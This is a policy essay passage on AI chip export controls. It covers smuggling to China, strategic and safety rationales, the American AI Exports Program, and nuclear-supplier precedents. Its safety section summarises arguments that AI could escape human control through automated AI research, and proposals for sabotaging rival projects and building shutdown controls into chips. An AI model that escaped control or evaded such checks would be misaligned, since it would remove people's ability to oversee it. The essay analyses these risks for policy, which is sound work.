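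Trade statistics are a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling would explain the difference well, because exporters have a strong reason to hide restricted chips from Malaysian customs, while importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, since selling them is legal within China. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), it found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. That would be roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its share of the server and cooling.

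Chinese companies can also use chips without bringing them into China. Fortune (2025) repeated a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, intending to train models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out this kind of use, which was generally lawful at the time and may be extensive. Industry sources quoted in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. This explains why the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted its latest rule to cover remote access as well as shipments.

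This evidence makes it hard to deny that many chips would still reach China through other countries if the controls covered China alone. It is much weaker support for the particular list of countries that now face licence requirements. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Of those three, only Malaysia is among the five countries that the Bureau added in November 2026, and none of the shipments went through Brazil. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low, so chips may also have been diverted through countries it doesn't mention. Still, a government that faces a licence requirement because of diversion could fairly ask for evidence of diversion through its territory.

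Other countries' export controls can also stop a shipment. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for AI chips of American origin to leave the country. In October 2026 Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that officials had caught a consignment falsely declared as electric components. The $12.2 million is small beside the $3 billion gap in the trade figures, so Malaysia's enforcement alone is not yet a substitute for American controls. But the United States has not always helped its partners enforce their laws. According to Teoh, Singapore's authorities told the press that they had received only "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 inquiry.

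### Does denial make rivals self-sufficient?

The main objection to the strategic case is that denying chips to China gives Chinese firms a protected market in which to develop their own. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Chinese makers had 41 percent of the country's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent. If this continues, the United States will have given up long-term influence over China's AI industry for a temporary lead.

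The market shares are weaker evidence than they seem, because barring the leading seller raises its rivals' share even if they produce no more chips than before. The test is whether China makes more and better chips than it would have without the controls, and nobody can observe that directly. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 to resume in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, which had been designed to comply with earlier American limits. The earlier ban may have taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, or Beijing may have wanted independence anyway.

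Defenders can reply more convincingly by pointing to the controls on chipmaking equipment, which the United States introduced along with the chip controls in 2022 and extended in 2024 to more machines and to high-bandwidth memory. These controls may leave Chinese chipmakers without the tools to supply their customers, even if they have plenty of them. Black-market prices in China suggest that this has happened. According to Epoch AI, smuggled Nvidia chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if they could get enough equally good domestic chips.

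The objection shows that the value of the controls depends on how quickly AI advances, not that they have failed. A lead of a few years could matter a great deal if AI reaches decisive military or economic capabilities in that time. If progress takes longer, China may have its own supply of chips, and other excluded states may be able to buy from it.

### The safety case

The safety argument does not depend on any country being a rival. Its premises are roughly these:

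1. Very capable AI could help small groups cause mass casualties, or could itself escape human control.
2. Defences will not improve fast enough to make wide access safe.
3. Building such AI takes large numbers of chips, which a government can count and trace.
4. So chips should go only to organisations that somebody can supervise.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the danger of misuse with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They argue that a similar group could do far more harm with an AI system that could guide it through designing a pathogen, obtaining the materials and spreading the result. They report that some AI systems without safeguards already beat experts on virology tests. Such tests measure knowledge, not the practical skill of making a weapon,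 so they don't establish how much an attacker would gain. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited similar warnings from American intelligence and homeland security officials when it explained the AI Diffusion Rule.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defenders cannot always keep up with attackers, even with AI's help, because a pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a treatment, and power and water companies may run faulty software for years because they cannot shut it down to repair it. They accept that defenders do better with products that are updated often, such as web browsers. They would therefore spread a technology widely if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. This principle is sensible but hard to apply to chips, since the same processor can help to design a vaccine or a pathogen. It supports controls on particular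 models and uses more directly than controls on hardware, though Hendrycks and colleagues propose both.

People could also lose control of AI without anyone intending harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes people becoming so dependent on automated decisions that they cannot take charge again, and individuals deliberately releasing an AI system without safeguards. Its main concern is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. It imagines an AI researcher that works 100 times faster than a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the whole effort sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. Developers could not safely rehearse the later stages, and existing safeguards offer only limited reliability. The paper concludes that an all-out recursion would probably end in a loss of control, though this is a judgement made without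 data on any such event.

The chapter on non-proliferation proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or relocation. Inspectors would check the chips in a data centre against the declared inventory, with the help of cameras that reveal tampering. They would also verify the disposal of obsolete chips.

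Another proposal is to put controls in the chips. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to reach it from known points, and could shut down if it were taken to an excluded country. It might also need regular authorisation from its supplier to keep running. These measures could make some refusals unnecessary, because a supplier that can trace a chip has less reason to withhold it. But they would also create a new kind of dependence, since a company in Jakarta, for example, would need foreign permission to keep using chips it had already bought.

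The AI Diffusion Rule included a milder version of the safety argument. The Bureau hoped that spreading AI in stages would give people time to understand each generation's risks and develop protections before the most advanced models and largest chip clusters spread worldwide. This is an argument for delay, and it does not require anyone to go without a given level of technology permanently.

### A danger that does not follow alliances

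If the danger is an uncontrolled AI system, people in Brazil have as much to fear from an accident in California as from one in Beijing. Yet American export controls do not limit how many chips a company may use in the United States. On safety grounds, it seems odd to restrict a mid-sized buyer in Bangkok but not the developers closest to the frontier.

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a state which loses control of its AI endangers every other state, whoever its allies are. So they direct their chip controls mainly at "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states) and rely on deterrence to restrain the great powers. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power knows that its rivals will sabotage any AI project they consider too dangerous. The methods range from spying and secretly corrupting a training run to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, strikes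 on data centres. They oppose an American crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, partly because China would not wait for it to succeed.

This reply is consistent, but it means that the main protection against the developers most likely to lose control is the threat of attack, not export controls. That threat works only if governments can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary data centre. Most countries also cannot sabotage an American or Chinese project, so they have no comparable way to restrain it, although their populations share the risk.

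The paper also mixes strategy and safety somewhat. Its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends its chips on to China, not to a small pariah state, and one of its aims is to keep the Western world "at the forefront" of AI.

A defender of alliance lines could argue that a large lead makes everyone safer, because a leader that doesn't fear being overtaken can be careful. That may be true if the leader slows down, but the country behind may become less careful as it tries to catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. They contrast this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first nuclear test, which was a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere.

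### Where the two cases part

The strategic case for withholding chips would apply to a Chinese laboratory even if it had excellent security, outside inspectors and strict limits on what its models may do, and the laboratory's competence might strengthen that case. On safety grounds alone, the same laboratory would be a better customer than a reckless American start-up. A Brazilian bank that needs a few hundred chips for fraud detection poses little danger on either view, as long as the chips stay at the bank.

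The supplier's own conduct affects the security case and the safety case differently. Sullivan wanted the United States to move faster at home while it held rivals back, and in the same speech he praised a law that set aside $52 billion for American semiconductor manufacturing and research. This is consistent with the security case, which aims to keep the country ahead. But a government that withholds chips because frontier AI is too dangerous, while its own companies race to build it, is not applying its argument consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that great powers open their AI projects to inspection and agree not to fortify their data centres against attack. They don't expect voluntary pauses to last, because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger a pause.

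The strategic case also has no natural end point. If the goal is the largest possible lead, no lead is ever enough, so the restrictions would continue until the rivalry ended or the supplier lost control of the technology. After leaving office, Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the United States should "compete like hell" and use intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict. That approach manages the rivalry but gives excluded countries no date or condition for lifting the restrictions.

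In principle, the safety reason for withholding an AI ability ends once defences against it are good enough. In practice, each new generation of AI could bring a new reason for delay, and some restrictions might have to be permanent if engineered pathogens always favour the attacker. A supplier concerned with safety could still say what evidence would lead it to relax a control, which a supplier seeking the greatest possible lead cannot easily do.

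### What defenders say they owe other countries

In his 2022 speech, Sullivan spoke mostly of obligations to partners. He wanted to act with allies, to give industry a chance to comment, and to tailor the controls to national security concerns. He also said the G7 countries were prepared to put tens of billions of dollars into technology infrastructure abroad, but he did not offer this as compensation for lost access to chips.

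In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security affirmed the American commitment to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and accepted that its controls should not unduly burden foreign users. It intended to let middle-tier countries develop any model short of the frontier. It also placed no new restrictions on using American models through applications and online interfaces, so a country without a large cluster of chips could still use the most advanced systems.

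Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge a duty not to interfere with ordinary users. They want a licensing system that can track chips without delaying lawful trade, and they want inspections partly so that great powers do not sabotage data centres that only run consumer services. They also advise building large AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would not endanger the surrounding population.

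For an excluded state, these are mostly promises to apply the controls with restraint. They are weaker than the commitments in proposed treaties that would give states access to compute in exchange for limits on its use. Under the Bureau's approach, a hospital in Brazil could use an American model over the internet, but only as long as the company running the model and the government regulating that company allowed it.

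## The commercial case for selling widely

Many American analysts, and the companies that sell chips and computing time, think it is a mistake to ration compute to friendly and neutral countries. They see no need for a treaty promising Brazil or Kenya a share of AI's benefits, because American companies already want to sell to both. In their view, Washington should make those sales easier and block only sales to adversaries.

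### The case against caps

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) appeared eight days after the AI Diffusion Rule and criticised the rule's caps on chip exports to middle-tier countries as an artificial scarcity. It argued that scarcity would raise prices and do harm well beyond AI, since people also use these chips to analyse large data sets, generate graphics and solve optimisation problems.

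It also objected to a limit on the cloud companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security would have approved to build abroad. A company with universal validation could have placed no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the top-tier countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those countries. Reaching the 7 percent limit in three countries would have left only 4 percent for all the others. Brookings expected companies to concentrate on big markets such as India and Brazil, which would still get less than they needed, while most other countries would get very little. That prediction is plausible because a few large sites are usually cheaper to run than many small ones, though a company could have spread its capacity more thinly.

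Another of the article's arguments is that foreign sales pay for the research behind the next generation of American chips, so the United States would eventually lose its lead without them. Fewer sales are lost when chips are scarce, because Nvidia can find another buyer for chips it cannot sell to Poland. Supply seems to have been tight in January 2026, when the Bureau made exporters certify that sales to China would not delay American customers' orders.

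Nvidia and Microsoft made similar arguments in early 2025. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and said it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, accepted security standards for data centres but opposed the limits on quantity, which he thought would push middle-tier countries towards Chinese suppliers, as had happened with 5G networks.

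Both companies had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips, so a cap on a country limits Nvidia's sales there. Microsoft's interest was more mixed, because the rule would have limited its growth abroad but also given it some protection from competition. As an American cloud company, it could have applied for approval and filled data centres that its local rivals could not. That makes its objection slightly more informative than Nvidia's. Neither company could cite orders lost because of the caps, which had not taken effect.

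### Do capped buyers turn to China?

The critics mainly claim that a country refused American chips will buy Chinese technology instead. Brookings predicted, without giving data, that Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates would invest in supply chains beyond the reach of American law and form closer technology ties with China. Such a supply chain would have to replace the design software, lithography machines and factories that now depend on American technology, which would be very difficult for Brazil.

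*The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025), a strategy paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that Chinese cloud companies in South-East Asia typically charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones. It also reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, within weeks of its release. Alibaba reportedly offers its Qwen3 models in 119 languages and dialects, compared with 12 for Meta's Llama 4, though Lu and Winter-Levy acknowledge that some of this may be marketing.

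These figures show that Chinese companies compete well on price and local languages, but they don't show that export limits send customers to them. Brazilians downloaded DeepSeek's free app when Brazilian companies could still buy any American chip they could afford. The figures suggest that many buyers would choose Chinese products even without a cap, though a cap that raised the price of American computing would presumably lead more buyers to do so.

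The caps applied to chips, and China had few to sell. IFP, a Washington think tank that advised the Commerce Department on export promotion, cites estimates that China made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025. IFP expected American vendors to produce about 11 million that year, or 14 to 55 times as many. Lu and Winter-Levy concede that China could not meet even its own demand and that only the United States could export advanced chips in large quantities. A middle-tier country that reached its cap in 2025 would have had no other source of chips for a large cluster.

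Lu and Winter-Levy want American companies to establish themselves before Chinese competitors do. DeepSeek's models can run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which are worse than Nvidia's but good enough for many routine tasks in a school or a government office. Once a government has trained its staff and written its software for one supplier's cloud, moving to another is expensive. A country turned away now might therefore start with a modest Chinese system and still be using it when China has better chips to export.

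This is a reasonable argument for selling early, but it is a forecast. IFP found that one Huawei and iFlytek package of hardware and software had been advertised to nearly 70 foreign countries, but it had no evidence of how many had bought it. The licence requirement of November 2026 may provide better evidence. If buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand start ordering Chinese systems instead of American ones, the critics will have an actual example to support their argument.

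### The American AI Exports Program

The United States has turned part of the commercial case into policy. In July 2025, two months after the Bureau abandoned the caps, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which promotes complete sets of American AI products to foreign buyers. The department has since renamed it the American SI Exports Program.

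Groups of companies, called consortia, apply to have their packages included. As the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) explains, each package in the first round had to cover five layers:

1. hardware for AI, including chips and data centres
2. systems for collecting, preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security for the models and the systems around them
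5. applications for a particular industry or task.

Diplomats and trade officials offer foreign governments and companies a choice of these packages. From 30 November 2026, companies can also apply for support with a single deal, in which case they need to supply only the layers that deal requires.

According to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, at least 51 percent of the hardware in an export package, by value, should be made in the United States, and the models should come from companies that Americans own and control. Chinese companies may not take part, and packages may not include Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies from other countries can join, but they can lead on hardware or models only by special exemption and only in their home country. With an exemption, the French developer Mistral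 could supply the models for a package sold in France but not for one sold in Senegal.

Officials have wide discretion over which packages to accept. CyberScoop reports that they decide based on "national interest", without a ranking or a fixed scoring formula, and that meeting the 51 percent target does not entitle a consortium to a place. The department received 78 applications and chose 33 consortia on 16 November 2026. India New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026) reports that 19 companies, including Microsoft, lead these consortia. Microsoft therefore now has a direct stake in this policy too.

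The chosen consortia get diplomatic support, faster review of export licences and priority referrals to federal lenders, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. But under the call for proposals in the Federal Register, selection does not guarantee financing, a licence or a contract. A buyer with no money can therefore be referred to a lender and still be refused a loan.

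Every package in the Exports Program must still comply with the export controls, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). If Brazil's health ministry chose a package and wanted to own the chips, someone would still have to apply for a licence, and the Exports Program could at most speed up the decision.

No country has to sign anything for its companies to buy a package, and the Commerce Department has not published a list of participating countries. Several governments have signed other agreements that are easy to mistake for membership. PanARMENIAN.Net's *Armenia, U.S. sign AI cooperation statement* (2026) reports that Armenia signed a declaration on AI cooperation with the United States in June 2026. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that in November,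 Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom joined the United States in the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. That declaration is part of Pax Silica, the State Department's supply chain initiative. Singapore signed it, but the Bureau's new licensing list, published the same month, still includes Singapore.

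Qatar has the most concrete arrangement. The United States will authorise exports to Qatar of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 200,000 will go to data centres operated by American companies, and up to 100,000 to Qatar's national AI company. The Bureau will monitor the sites, which must control physical and remote access and check their customers' identities.

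### Countries that cannot pay

Open trade is worth a great deal to a rich state that the AI Diffusion Rule's caps would have held back, such as Qatar. The country has about three million people, and its deal allows American companies to export tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips there. The share going to Qatar's own company alone is twice the 50,000 H100s that the rule would have allowed the country as a basic allocation, and the difference is larger if the chips are newer.

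In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya. At about 1.4 kilowatts per installed chip, it could have held about 700,000 H100s. According to IFP, construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because too few customers wanted to pay for the computing. The United States never enforced an export cap, so removing one would not have helped. Nigeria has more than 19,000 technology start-ups, but when Lu and Winter-Levy wrote, the large American cloud companies had built no full-scale data centre there, only one limited Amazon facility in Lagos.

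Advocates of selling widely know about this problem. Lu and Winter-Levy want the government to offer cheaper loans for data centres in a few important countries, including Kenya and Nigeria. They also suggest working with the World Bank, which authorised $117.5 billion in financing in 2024, compared with $8.4 billion from the Export-Import Bank, the American government's export lender. IFP recommends smaller packages, or cloud services from a neighbouring country, until local demand grows. These are sensible ways to reach poorer buyers, but they depend on subsidies or on waiting for demand, and neither would oblige the United States to supply a country it considers unimportant.

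### Access that another government can end

A buyer also needs to know that it will still have access in five years. A Brazilian buyer owns the chips it has already bought, but replacements, extra capacity and cloud services depend on later decisions in Washington. On the day it named the 33 consortia, the Commerce Department also issued the rule requiring licences for Brazil and Indonesia, both of which Lu and Winter-Levy had named as priority markets. Access to models is no more secure than access to chips. GPPi notes that in 2026 the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models and later lifted them.

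Some supporters consider this power over buyers an advantage. Lu and Winter-Levy like cloud services partly because the supplier can restrict them when necessary. IFP likes them partly because they "align commercial success with long-term dependence on American infrastructure". The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues more bluntly that the government can now "leverage its market dominance" in its own economic and security interests. Even a foreign minister who is not hostile to the United States could read these documents and worry about buying all five layers from American companies.

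GPPi describes two ways Washington could use this leverage. Washington could make access to restricted chips conditional on also buying American products in the other layers, or it could offer concessions on other issues to countries that choose American technology over Chinese technology or their own. There is no evidence that the Exports Program has done either so far. Still, a country with an American cloud, American models and American applications would find it much harder to refuse later American demands than one that had bought only chips.

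One remedy IFP proposes is for the United States to favour data centres inside the buyer's country, where local courts have some authority. Another is confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while the chip is processing it, so the cloud company cannot read a hospital's records. Buyers could also get tools for testing American models themselves. These measures would help against spying and exaggerated claims, but buyers could still be cut off, because IFP wants American companies to keep control of the computing capacity.

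Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, propose that foreign buyers choose among competing American bids, so that no single company can lock them in. Competition would protect buyers from high prices or poor service, but not from the Commerce Department, which can stop all the bidders at once.

Lu and Winter-Levy's proposal is closer to a benefit-sharing bargain than to ordinary trade. In return for American help, they would ask countries to align with US export controls, secure their data centres and remove Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. The buyer would be making lasting commitments, but the United States would not make an equally lasting one, such as promising to keep approving licences for as long as the buyer complied.

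### Private money and public funds

The best reply to these objections is that private investment in AI far exceeds the public money available. IFP puts the combined funding of the Export-Import Bank and the US International Development Finance Corporation at about $305 billion over six years, roughly $51 billion a year, which has to cover energy, transport, mining and everything else the two agencies support. The largest American cloud companies were expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026, nearly thirteen times that annual figure. As of 2025, American companies had also made more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States. Even a successful international fund for sharing compute would probably raise only a small fraction of these sums, so a bargain that discouraged private investors could easily leave the world with less computing capacity.

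The comparison somewhat overstates private investment, because the $650 billion includes what the companies build at home. It also shows little about who gets the capacity. Companies build where they expect customers, and IFP counted only 33 countries with any public cloud computing for AI in mid-2025. A much smaller public fund could matter more to the remaining countries than another $100 billion spent in Virginia or the Gulf.

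Public money can also attract private money. A loan guarantee lowers the buyer's borrowing costs, and insurance against war or expropriation can persuade a company to build where it otherwise would not. But Winter-Levy and Tawil point out that government support achieves most when it pays for projects that companies would not undertake alone, which are also the ones most likely to fail for lack of customers. They worry that the Exports Program will avoid this risk by backing deals that would have gone ahead anyway.

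## The charge that supplier clubs are cartels and impose technology apartheid

Critics of the American chip controls often compare them with the nuclear trade, where buyer countries have complained about suppliers for decades. Some call the suppliers a cartel, which implies that they restrict sales for profit. Others call the rules apartheid, which implies that they assign countries to fixed ranks. Diplomats used both words about nuclear technology long before anyone applied them to AI chips.

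### A group that met in private

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a Canadian reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards, the checks meant to keep nuclear material in civilian use, had been "lousy". The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) traces his response.

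The NPT required safeguards on nuclear exports, but it did little to stop exporters from selling the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Exporters were also competing for orders, and American officials feared France would undercut the others by selling without safeguards. Kissinger chose a "low visibility" meeting of the countries with the most advanced nuclear industries over a large public conference, and in 1975 seven governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada.

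France, which had refused to sign the NPT, was the hardest to recruit. Its diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear "haves" and seeming to gang up on other countries. This was one of the earliest complaints about a nuclear cartel. Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, which gave France a veto, and France went on to help found it.

The nuclear suppliers kept their guidelines secret until 1978. *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1977), a confidential State Department cable, explains that publishing them would help defuse criticism of "a secret cartel", whose decisions outsiders may have imagined to be stricter than they were. American officials also insisted that new members be approved unanimously, partly so that nobody could block tighter rules by bringing in governments that opposed them.

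These records support the complaint that exporters wrote rules for importers without consulting them. They give much less support to the idea that the exporters wanted profit. The officials mainly worried about the spread of weapons, though in one State Department paper they also worried that more nuclear powers would mean less American influence.

### What India meant by apartheid

India's representative M.A. Husain used the phrase "atomic apartheid" during the NPT negotiations in 1967 and 1968, before the suppliers' group existed. According to *NPT@50*, an issue brief from the Indian defence institute IDSA, the dispute was about peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers hoped to use for mining and digging harbours. The United States offered to carry out such explosions for other countries as a commercial service. India wanted the technology itself, and called the offer an "atomic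 commercial super-monopoly" as well as apartheid. A country that may use an American AI model over the internet, but needs Washington's permission to buy the chips, could make a similar complaint today.

The Indian government also had private reasons. IDSA quotes internal notes from April 1968 showing that officials had already decided to reject the treaty, wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, and were choosing the arguments that would best justify the decision. Husain himself wrote that the distinction between peaceful and military explosives was "scientifically untenable". Suppliers were therefore right to be wary of a promise of peaceful use. India's public argument could still be true, since a government can use a sound argument for selfish reasons.

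The best-known version of the phrase is about who may have a nuclear deterrent. Jaswant Singh (1998), an adviser to India's prime minister, wrote *Against Nuclear Apartheid* to defend the nuclear tests India had carried out that May. He pointed out that most countries either had nuclear weapons or were protected by an ally's, while Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. He called these "differentiated standards of national security" a kind of "international nuclear apartheid". He wanted either universal disarmament or equal security for all, so anyone who quotes him against chip controls is applying his phrase to a different complaint.

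A critic in the regional magazine Himal Southasian disputed his account, writing that India was militarily safer before the tests than it had been ten years earlier, and that fighting "nuclear apartheid" had nothing to do with the real reasons for testing.

### Supercomputers, rocket engines and an exemption

Export refusals gave India a more direct grievance against the suppliers. In the 1980s the United States turned down India's request for a Cray supercomputer, and later approved a slower one for weather forecasting. In 1991 India's space agency agreed to buy cryogenic rocket engines, which burn supercooled fuel, and the technology to make them from a Soviet company. The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, another supplier club, and imposed sanctions on both sides in 1992. Russia then withheld the technology and supplied only engines.

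The supercomputer is the closer precedent for AI chips, because the same machine could forecast a monsoon or simulate a warhead. India went on to build nuclear weapons, so the American worry had some basis. But the refusals did not keep either technology from India permanently. India had built its own parallel supercomputer by 1991 and successfully flew its own cryogenic engine in 2014.

The nuclear restrictions ended differently, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India on 6 September 2008. Since 1992 the group had supplied non-nuclear-weapon states only if they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, which India could not do without giving up its weapons. The group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that the United States had drafted the decision and that members adopted it by consensus. The peace organisation WILPF accused the United States of putting "strong-arm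 pressure" on six governments that had opposed the exemption.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) allowed members to supply India's safeguarded civilian programme in view of India's commitments, including to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the group's export guidelines. India therefore agreed to apply the rules of a club in which it had no vote. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), Singh nevertheless welcomed a "momentous decision" that marked the end of "the technology denial regime".

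The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India ended the country's exclusion from nuclear trade. Indonesia, which has no nuclear weapons, had to open all its nuclear activities to inspection to qualify for the same trade, while India could keep its military facilities closed. Supporters of the exemption could argue that inspecting part of India's programme was better than inspecting very little of it. But the group wrote the exemption for India alone and set no general standard that other countries could try to meet. This is probably the best evidence for the charge that supplier clubs bend their rules for countries that matter to their leading members.

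### The non-aligned countries' own rule for refusing

The largest group of critics is the Non-Aligned Movement, an association of mostly developing countries that began during the Cold War. According to BASIC's *Keeping the “Non” in the Non-Nuclear Weapon States* (2018), 116 of its members belong to the NPT, and only India and Pakistan do not. Most of these countries, unlike India, gave up nuclear weapons by treaty and want what they understood the treaty to offer in return.

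Non-aligned states bring this complaint to the conferences that review the NPT every few years. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Working Paper Presented by the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties* (2010) protested the persistence of "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries". It argued that the treaty requires only that peaceful technology be under full safeguards, and does not let suppliers withhold it because they consider it sensitive. Indonesia repeated the protest for the group in New York on 4 May 2026. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) blames "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes" for some of the restrictions. Six months later the United States added Indonesia to its list of countries whose buyers need a licence for AI chips.

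These governments accept that some exports should be refused. In their 2010 paper, they demanded a complete ban on nuclear supplies to Israel while it stayed outside the treaty and kept facilities closed to inspectors. They also wanted full safeguards as a condition for supplying any other country outside the treaty, which would have ruled out the exemption India had received two years earlier. They want one published condition for everybody, with inspectors rather than exporters deciding who meets it. Buyers of AI chips have no comparable test to pass. The closest equivalent was the advance approval of data-centre operators, which the United States abolished in November 2026.

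### From reactors to chips

Officials who apply the critique to AI tend to use milder words. China's government stated it most directly in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, technological monopolies, and unilateral measures that disrupt supply chains. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and listed the chip shortage among the obstacles.

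Other governments have talked more about access than about blame. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, listed compute among the things developing countries most lack. In their Rio de Janeiro declaration of July 2025, the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, China, India and Indonesia, called for inclusive access to AI and for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance. A country can want these things without believing that export controls cause the shortage. These statements are evidence that many governments want more compute, but much weaker evidence that they reject the controls.

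Writers from restricted countries are blunter. *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), by the Indian law student Shivam Kumar, compares the AI Diffusion Rule with the NPT because both sort countries into ranks. Raj Shekhar, who works on responsible AI at the Indian software industry association Nasscom, attributes the rule to "unchecked paranoia". Jai Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, written at a Brazilian law school, objects to one country depriving others of a general technology.

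Together, the officials and the writers make four claims:

1. Suppliers make rules without the countries that have to live with them.
2. They treat countries differently according to alliance.
3. The rules give the suppliers a commercial advantage.
4. The resulting hierarchy is permanent.

### Who makes the rules, and for whom

The complaint about exclusion from rule-making is stronger for chips than for nuclear goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has grown from seven members to 48, including Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa, and any member can block a decision. For AI chips, the United States decides alone and then asks a few other governments to cooperate. No other government has the kind of veto over American chip licences that France had in the nuclear group in 1975, so "club" is a loose description of the arrangement.

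Kumar suggests that broader participation is possible. During the Cold War, a Western committee called CoCom controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996, with more members, published lists and regular reviews. But Kumar also reports that Russia, a Wassenaar member, has effectively blocked the group from adding new controls on advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine. Because rivals with a veto can block controls aimed at them, a more workable reform might give other countries a right to be heard and to be told the reasons for decisions, but no veto. Kumar asks for roughly this, while conceding that any new system would still divide countries into groups.

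Alliances explain less about who gets access to AI compute than the critics suggest. The top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule did consist entirely of close American partners. But Shekhar points out that the same rule would have capped India, which belongs to the Quad, a security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia. It would also have capped Poland, a NATO ally. China has since gained a route to H200s, while Singapore, a long-standing security partner of the United States, is now on the licensing list. Access seems to depend on a changing mix of trust, bargaining power and worry about diversion.

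Shekhar accepts controls on China, and on countries that help it evade them, as long as the United States identifies those countries by "evidence rather than speculation". This is a more precise objection than the charge of favouring allies, and it applies to the November 2026 list because the Bureau gave no country-by-country evidence for it.

### Are the suppliers a cartel?

In economics, a cartel is a group of competing sellers who agree to limit output, fix prices or divide up customers so that they earn more than they would by competing. Limiting output pays only if the price rises enough. Suppose that several sellers make 100 chips at a cost of $10,000 each and sell them for $30,000, which gives them a total profit of $2 million. If they agree to make only 80, they need a price above $35,000 to gain anything, because

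80 × ($35,000 − $10,000) = $2,000,000.

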